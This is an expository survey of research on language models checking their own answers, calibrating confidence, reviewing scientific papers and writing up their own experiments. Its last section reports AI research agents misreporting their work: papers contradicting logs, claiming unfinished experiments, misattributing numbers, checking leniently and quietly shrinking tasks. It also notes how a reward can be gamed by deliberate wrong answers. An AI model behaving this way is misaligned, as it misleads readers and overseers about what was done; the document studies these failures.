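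For the hardest problems, the final model generated 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real flaws in its own proof.

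This is good evidence that a model can learn to find many of its own errors in competition mathematics. But the verifier learned from human grades, so the result doesn't show that models can check themselves without such training. It also covers only a few competitions, whose problems are all known to have solutions.

Repeated checks catch only the flaws that the model can sometimes detect. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, a faulty proof will pass all 64 checks about once in 850 attempts. If the model has learned a false theorem and never flags it as false, a proof that depends on it can pass every time.

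### Using a self-check to decide which answers to trust

A model that can't correct its answers may still assign higher confidence to those that are more likely to be right. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small open models on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Each model chose the multiple-choice option with the highest average token log-probability. Phalod then asked the same model whether that answer was correct and took the probability of "True" as its confidence.

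He compared this self-check with two measures that need no second request, one based on the average of the token log-probabilities and the other on their sum. The table shows the AUROC for each. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
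| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

For three models, the self-check was much better than the average on ARC. If Qwen-7B answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate would be 12% with the self-check, compared with 36% using the average and 15% using the sum. On TruthfulQA, the self-check was worse than the average for three of the five models and worse than the sum for all five. TinyLlama usually gave higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

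The wording of the request also mattered. When Phalod asked Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer, its AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. Sometimes the self-check separated right from wrong answers better than the average did, but had a worse Brier score or ECE.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but not when it has learned a misconception. The two question sets differ in other ways, so this explanation remains uncertain. TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill also got only about 28% of the ARC questions right, little better than guessing among four options, so they may have lacked the knowledge to check their answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a reasoning model, but it had to judge each answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would check an answer if it could reason first.

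### How ownership changes a rating

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model rates an answer differently when the answer appears to be its own. They used six open models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They placed each of a question's four options in the model's part of the conversation and, separately, in the user's, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Each time, they asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

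| How the model expressed confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Choice of seven phrases, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

These are averages, and the effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The bias also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, was 8 to 22 points more confident in its "own" MMLU answers, depending on the method.

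Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose reducing overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as though the user had supplied it. This requires no retraining, but some overconfidence remains. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should total 100%. On average it totalled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

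The extra confidence applied to both right and wrong answers, so removing it improves calibration more clearly than discrimination. In the percentage test, the researchers also changed "your answer" to "the answer" in the request, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

### Why models miss their own errors

A model that lacks a fact or has learned a false one will have the same problem when it reviews its answer. This may explain the weaker results on TruthfulQA, although Phalod didn't test the cause directly.

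Models may also favour text to which they assign a high probability, which could explain the preference for their own writing that Kamitani and Shirakawa mention. But this can't explain the ownership effect, because the answer was identical in both positions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer. If so, disguising who wrote the answer should reduce the ownership effect, but a preference for high-probability text would remain.

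The request can also influence the result. Asking a model to find problems may prompt it to change a correct answer. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2 initially solved 62.0% of the GSM8K problems, but after one review its accuracy fell to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording of the request. Asking a model to judge whether a statement is true can instead make it too ready to agree.

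### Judging published hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers were true or false, and compared its answers with the papers' findings. They repeated each question ten times, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, but accuracy on hypotheses the studies had not supported was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025.

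The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most of the hypotheses were supported. Let $q$ be the share of supported hypotheses. Even if GPT-5 mini judged all of these correctly, its overall accuracy of 80% implies that

$$q + 0.164\,(1-q) = 0.80,$$

which gives $q = 0.76$. If it made any mistakes on the supported hypotheses, $q$ must be higher. Someone who always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%.

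Cicek and colleagues report an accuracy of 60% after adjusting for chance. Washington State University's press release about the study, *AI gets a D*, describes this as "about 60% better than chance". The adjustment assumes that guessing is right half the time. Cohen's kappa, which instead uses the actual shares of "true" answers and supported hypotheses, would be at most about 0.23. A "true" verdict is also weak evidence for any particular hypothesis. GPT-5 mini accepted 83.6% of the unsupported hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio for its "true" verdicts is at most $1/0.836$, or about 1.2.

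Repeating the question would often have failed to reveal a wrong answer. In 2025, the model answered correctly all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses but incorrectly all ten times for 13.9%. Both models are now old, and GPT-5 mini was a small version even when new, so the result doesn't establish how current frontier models would perform. An unsupported hypothesis may also be true if the original study was too small to detect the effect.

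### Finding errors in scientific papers

Checking a whole paper is harder than judging one claim, because the model also has to locate the error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers in ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Ten models received the text and figures and had to list every error they could find.

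OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors (recall). Of the errors it reported, 6.1% matched a known one (precision), so a reader would have to check about 16 reported errors to find one match. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

Genuine errors missing from the list could lower the models' measured precision, but experts who examined reports on several withdrawn papers found only one, a wrong unit. Most of the other reports were mistakes by the models. For example, o3 flagged the acid concentrations in a chemistry paper as contradictory, when one was the concentration before mixing and the other was the concentration in the final mixture.

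Newer systems find many more mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's own systems on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections for separate AI agents to examine, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, PAT constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the single request had accepted.

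Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all error types and comes from stricter matching. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors, so the comparison probably overstates the progress. The retractions and corrections were also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The test counted known errors found but not false alarms. In trials at two computer science conferences, only 56% and 65% of the authors who answered a survey considered PAT's feedback mostly or entirely factual.

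AI reviews can be precise but incomplete. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with human assessments. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but raised only 27% of the points in the human rubric. Claude Opus models raised 38% to 39%, with a precision of 71% to 76%. These precision figures aren't comparable with SPOT's, which counts only errors that authors had acknowledged. Because the AI reviews missed most of the rubric's points, the absence of a criticism from such a review is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

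### Whether a second model catches different errors

Copies of the same model add little by debating each other. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 discuss GSM8K problems for two rounds. The debate used nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Different models can have different strengths. In four attempts on SPOT, GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and o3 found none, although o3 was far better at finding faulty equations. But sometimes one model does best on several types of error. *FLAWS* (2025) tested five models on errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted into papers. GPT-5 ranked first for each of the three error types with enough examples to compare, though for one type its lead was negligible.

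*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested more directly how much using several models helps, by planting 100 errors in papers and running versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on them. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any single model, and all the general-purpose models together caught 91. Some of this gain may come from repeated runs, but the result suggests that another model can catch many of the errors one model misses.

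The models still missed more of the same errors than they would have by chance. GPT-5.5 missed 29%, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48% and Gemini 3 Flash missed 64%. If their misses were independent, all four would miss the same error only

$$0.29 \times 0.41 \times 0.48 \times 0.64 \approx 0.037$$

of the time, or about 4 times in 100. The full group, which included several more models, missed 9. This may be because some errors are hard for any checker, not because the models share a particular blind spot. And since the errors were planted, the test doesn't show how often a second model would accept a mistake that the first had made itself.

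Adding checkers also produces more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, a person may have to examine about 100 reported problems to find it.

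## Experiments: how well stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers can get a confidence value from a language model in several ways, and the values for the same answer can differ widely.

### Ways of getting a confidence value

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. If it gives "June" a probability of 0.5 and then "15" a probability of 0.8, the date has a probability of 0.4. Some researchers average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so that long answers don't score lower for being long. Either figure depends on the wording as well as the claim. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Even a model that puts all its probability on this answer may split it between the two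 wordings. Lettered multiple-choice options avoid this problem because each answer is a single token.

A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the final answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning was doubtful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured an ECE of 0.36 for the answer probabilities of a model that was right 63% of the time, which suggests an average confidence of about 99%. Yet the small differences between these probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than any other method they tried on that task, with an AUROC of 0.72.

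A second method is the self-check that Phalod used, in which the model judges its own answer and the probability it assigns to "True" is taken as its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True) and found that it improved when the model first saw several of its own answers to the question. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. Predictions from models trained on trivia helped identify which arithmetic and coding questions the models could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

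Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. Their users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, either with the answer or afterwards, or they can ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) develops the second approach. The simplest form of its method has three steps.

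1. The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "1953" and "It was in 1953" belong together.
3. The semantic entropy is calculated from the share $p_k$ of answers in each group:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, their semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of one correct answer would have an entropy of 2.30, the same as ten answers with different meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). A scientist still needs questions with known answers to convert semantic entropy into a probability.

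### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy is good at detecting answers that the model makes up differently each time, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It misses errors that the model makes consistently. If a wrong date is common in the training text and the model gives it 97% of the time, ten samples will all give that date in about 74% of cases ($0.97^{10}$). In those cases the entropy will be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Taking more samples would measure more precisely how often the model gives that date, but wouldn't show that the date is wrong.

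Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer to trivia questions. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each question once and then three more times. All three extra answers agreed with the first in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have accepted 6 of the 17 errors.

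### What post-training does to calibration

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the answer probabilities of models such as T5 were poorly calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got better results with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

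Post-training can make a model's confidence less well calibrated. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested the model on part of MMLU before and after post-training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found similar miscalibration in models trained on human preferences, but a single temperature adjustment corrected much of it. Adjusting the temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the answer options, so at least in those models, the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme.

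Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect on stated percentages. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, its AUROC was 0.50 and its Brier score was 0.37, the score a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% every time. The ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between accuracy and stated confidence. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

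### Recent tests of stated percentages

The confidence percentages that newer models give can be quite informative on short factual questions. Meyer and colleagues compared three methods on 99 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | Sonnet 5: AUROC | Sonnet 5: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Probability of being true, asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
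| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Stating the confidence with the answer requires no separate query and did much better than agreement at separating right from wrong answers. But eight or nine errors per model are too few to determine which of the first two methods is better. TriviaQA is also an old public benchmark, so the models may have seen its questions in training. The researchers list only "DreamAI" as their affiliation.

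Meyer and colleagues also rephrased the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed. The stated probability changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, it crossed 80%, so a rule such as "check everything below 80%" would have selected different answers depending on the wording.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues examined DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and found that four were correct answers and one concerned a disputed question. They didn't recheck the answers marked as correct, so their correction could only raise the measured accuracy.

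ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided public questions. The first author wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered all of them three times. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

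The paper's main claim is that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated model, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. But it reports a Brier score of 0.103 for both. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't show on its own which model was better calibrated.

Each score is more informative when compared with the score from stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and always stating 82.7% would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual confidence levels improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, and always stating 70.5% would have given a score of 0.208. The volunteer actually scored 0.105, an improvement of 0.103, so the volunteer's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. This was one person with internet access and a minute per question, so the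 result may not hold for people in general.

The test has other weaknesses. On the "unknowable" questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right much more often, so some of the correct options must have been easy to guess. Some models refused to quote from books for copyright reasons, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so those models' scores partly reflect copyright policy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

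With so few questions, chance alone produces a noticeable calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 200 questions with confidence near 80%, and researchers divided them into ten bins of 20, the ECE would average about 0.07. Small differences in ECE on a test of this size are therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

### Questions with exactly known uncertainty

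The single outcome of a real event doesn't reveal how probable it was. Life tables give probabilities for ages at death, but most subjects have nothing comparable. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to produce known probabilities. In one of its three invented settings, hidden factors and a fixed rule determine whether a journal accepts a paper, and the model reads a memo that describes only some of those factors. Because the researchers know how often each combination of hidden factors occurs, they can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo, which is 86.0% for one of the memos.

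They scored each stated probability $q$ against the true probability $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The measure is 0 when the stated and true probabilities are equal. For the memo with a true probability of 86%, stating 80% gives 0.012 and stating 95% gives 0.059. The measure also penalizes a forecaster who states the overall acceptance rate for every memo, which is perfectly calibrated but ignores everything in the memo.

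Each of the 16 models could study 25 example memos with their outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities for peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two settings, credit risk and covert messages between AI agents. Half of the models were "decision models", built specifically to output probabilities, and this group had most of the best combinations of price and accuracy. Dai and colleagues also found that in two of the settings, a common way of estimating calibration error within subgroups gave a nonzero error even for the true probabilities, because it relied on a limited number of outcomes.

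These simulations are strong evidence of how well models estimate probabilities from a few examples. They are weaker evidence of whether a model can detect when its own memory or reasoning has failed, because even a perfect reader of the memo would remain uncertain.

### Hedging words and confidence in longer text

Scientific prose expresses confidence with words such as "probably" and "may", and seldom with percentages. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use such words consistently, even if their meaning differs from what people would expect. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to hedge when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled further answers and took the share that didn't contradict it as the model's internal confidence. They then averaged this confidence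 over all the sentences with a given expression to find the confidence level that the expression stood for.

Within one dataset, the average predicted the confidence behind new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied an average from one dataset to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. The expressions also corresponded to similar confidence levels, so a reader could tell little from them about which sentences were more certain.

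Most models kept the expressions in a similar order from one dataset to the next. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader may therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but not much from its choice between "probably" and "possibly". Internal confidence here means agreement between samples, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer counts as highly confident.

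Confidence percentages can work in longer text if each claim gets its own. In the workshop paper *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli and colleagues (2026) split answers into short factual claims, scored each one and corrected the scores using questions with known answers. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling of whole answers. But the AUROC was also lower, at 0.623 compared with 0.765, so the better-calibrated scores were worse at showing which answers to check. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the method had a higher ECE than the uncorrected answer probabilities.

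Splitting an answer into claims worked badly on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. With this method, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling and 0.112 for a method in which one model cross-examines another. Splitting doesn't help if the model has learned a misconception, because the model will be confident in each claim that follows from it. All the models in this test are now old.

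Meyer and colleagues tested a newer model on 100 claims from short biographies. The average stated confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. Five false claims are too few to estimate calibration. Such text is also hard to label. The automatic judge originally marked 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts.

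### Training a model to state its confidence

Since rewarding correct answers alone encourages overconfidence, Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

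The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, and the second is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%.

The first part of the reward is necessary because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could deliberately answer wrong and state 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would bring this problem back. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward would be $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would earn 0.

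Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They supplied a set of paragraphs with each question but sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Unfamiliar sets: ECE |
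|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the training. On unfamiliar questions, the error with the new reward was less than half that of the ordinary model but seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error as often high and found that the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

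A separate experiment trained the model on mathematics, and the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Using a second model gave the same ECE but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary reward. All of this evidence comes from one small model. The training also needs known answers, so using it for questions that can't be checked assumes, as with any other calibration, that the calibration transfers to them.

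### Telling models what an error costs

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tells it in the question how heavily errors are penalized. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error, so the thresholds for answering were 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

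With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, where wrong answers were penalized 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. The negative scores also mean that each model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the confidence threshold it was told to use.

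Kalai and colleagues then added a consistency check. The model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the share of correct answers when the instructions stated no penalty, and the average score when they stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Score with stated penalty, no check | Score with stated penalty, with check |
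|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check improves every model's score when the question states a penalty, but it would lower every score on an ordinary leaderboard. The experiment supports the argument that scoring by accuracy discourages caution, but it doesn't show how a model would behave after being trained on questions that state a penalty.

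A smaller comparison shows that whether a model abstains can depend on whether it is able to answer correctly. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and was right on about 43% of those it answered. When instructed to guess, it declined only 1.5%, and its overall accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. It was right on only about 9% of the additional questions it answered, so it had mostly declined the ones it was likely to get wrong.

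### Predicting results before anyone can look them up

The closest test of confidence about unknown answers is to check a model's predictions against results it can't have seen. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues introduced BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each test item pairs the original abstract of a recent neuroscience paper with a copy that has a different result but the same background and methods. The model chooses the version to which it assigns the higher probability as text. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

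The researchers measured confidence by the difference between the probabilities of the two versions, and the models were right more often when the difference was larger. Confidence can therefore help to rank predictions about new findings, but the models didn't state any percentages, so the result doesn't show that a stated 80% would come true 80% of the time. The papers were already public, so the researchers had to test for memorisation. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than predicting a result from the methods alone.

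Later studies reduced the risk of memorisation by using unpublished work. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the effects of survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished. A correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

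Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, which was to predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and connected it to a paper search. It was right 77% of the time on published ideas that postdated the base model's training, and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas. If its confidence had been calibrated on the published ideas, it would therefore probably have been overconfident on the unpublished ones.

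ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, rules out memorisation by asking for probabilities of events that haven't happened yet and scoring them once the outcomes are known. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters did better than the best language model. That result is two years old, and most of the questions concern markets, politics and other public events rather than laboratory results. But the same procedure would work for planned experiments if researchers recorded a model's probabilities before collecting the data.

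## Experiments: whether papers written by AI agents match the work behind them

An AI agent that runs its own experiments leaves code, logs and result files. Anyone with access to these can check whether the agent's paper describes the work it did, even if nobody knows the answer to the scientific question.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such records to test nine agents. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, and the conditions that the agent's paper had to meet. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it for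 up to five rounds to review and improve its work.

Each submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity meant that the paper matched the code and logs and contained no fabricated or unverifiable claims. Completeness meant that the agent supplied everything the task required, including records such as a plan written before the tests. Sufficiency meant that the results met the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed criteria for each condition, and the scientists corrected them. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then graded every submission four times.

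None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed on integrity, only one was complete, and none met every success condition. A paper could have more than one integrity problem. The most common were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had never completed (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones. Many of the mismatches were small. *Beyond fabrication*, a reanalysis of the same submissions, describes one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

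A paper failed if it missed any of the roughly 18 integrity criteria the judge applied, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the criteria and passed on 4 of its 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while the other six agents passed on none. The strict pass rule doesn't explain the results of those six, because none of their papers met even 90% of the criteria.

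Lee and colleagues did not grade human-written papers the same way, so their results can't show whether agents report their work less accurately than people do. Human-written papers contain reporting errors too. *Beyond fabrication* cites a check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

### How errors survived the agents' own checks

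Lee and colleagues read the step-by-step records of 64 runs, covering all nine agents. In 58 they found lenient self-verification, meaning the agent treated a limited check as proof of meeting a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the program that launched its experiments included these families only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a second program to check whether the experiments were complete, but gave it the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The four planned runs at setting 6 were not on that list, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. In later reviews, the agent relied on that count without going back to the plan.

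The checker read real files and counted them correctly, but it wasn't an independent check of completeness because its list of what should exist came from the program that had made the mistake. Comparing the results with the plan would have exposed the gap without any new data or scientific judgement.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but recorded the shortfall or settled for a worse result instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for modelling the forces between atoms. The method beat the established one when trained on 80% of the data, but did worse when fitted to all of it and on three further materials. After many attempts to improve it, the agent wrote up these results and checked that its records were complete. Such a paper fails the scientist's standard but doesn't mislead readers. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the task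 without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

Nearly all the inspected runs involved lenient checking and no paper met the full standard, so there was no group of strict, successful agents to compare them with. The records show how particular errors survived, but not how many papers would have passed with better checks. Longer runs don't appear to help. Papers that passed on integrity took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but the difference disappeared when *Beyond fabrication* adjusted for the agent and the task.

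### Invented and misattributed numbers

An unsupported number may be invented or misattributed. For *Beyond fabrication*, annotators traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The annotators found the right source for 158 of them. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 did not appear at all. After an adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

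In one case, the agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files this was the baseline's value. In other cases, an agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three. These errors can mislead readers as badly as invented numbers. For example, crediting the baseline's score to the new method makes the method look better than the evidence supports.

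The count of misattributed numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many values that a wrong number often matches one by chance. When the researchers altered reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. Even if the agents had invented every unsupported number, most would probably have appeared there too. A match suggests misattribution only if the entry is closely related to the claim, as the baseline's fidelity was. *Beyond fabrication* describes only a few of the 47 as matches with unrelated entries, such as a timer reading of 1.57 seconds for a reported multiplier of 1.57. Misattribution is still the likelier explanation for most of the 47, but the true proportion is less certain than "four in five" implies. A missing number does not prove fabrication either, because the agent may have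 computed it without saving it.

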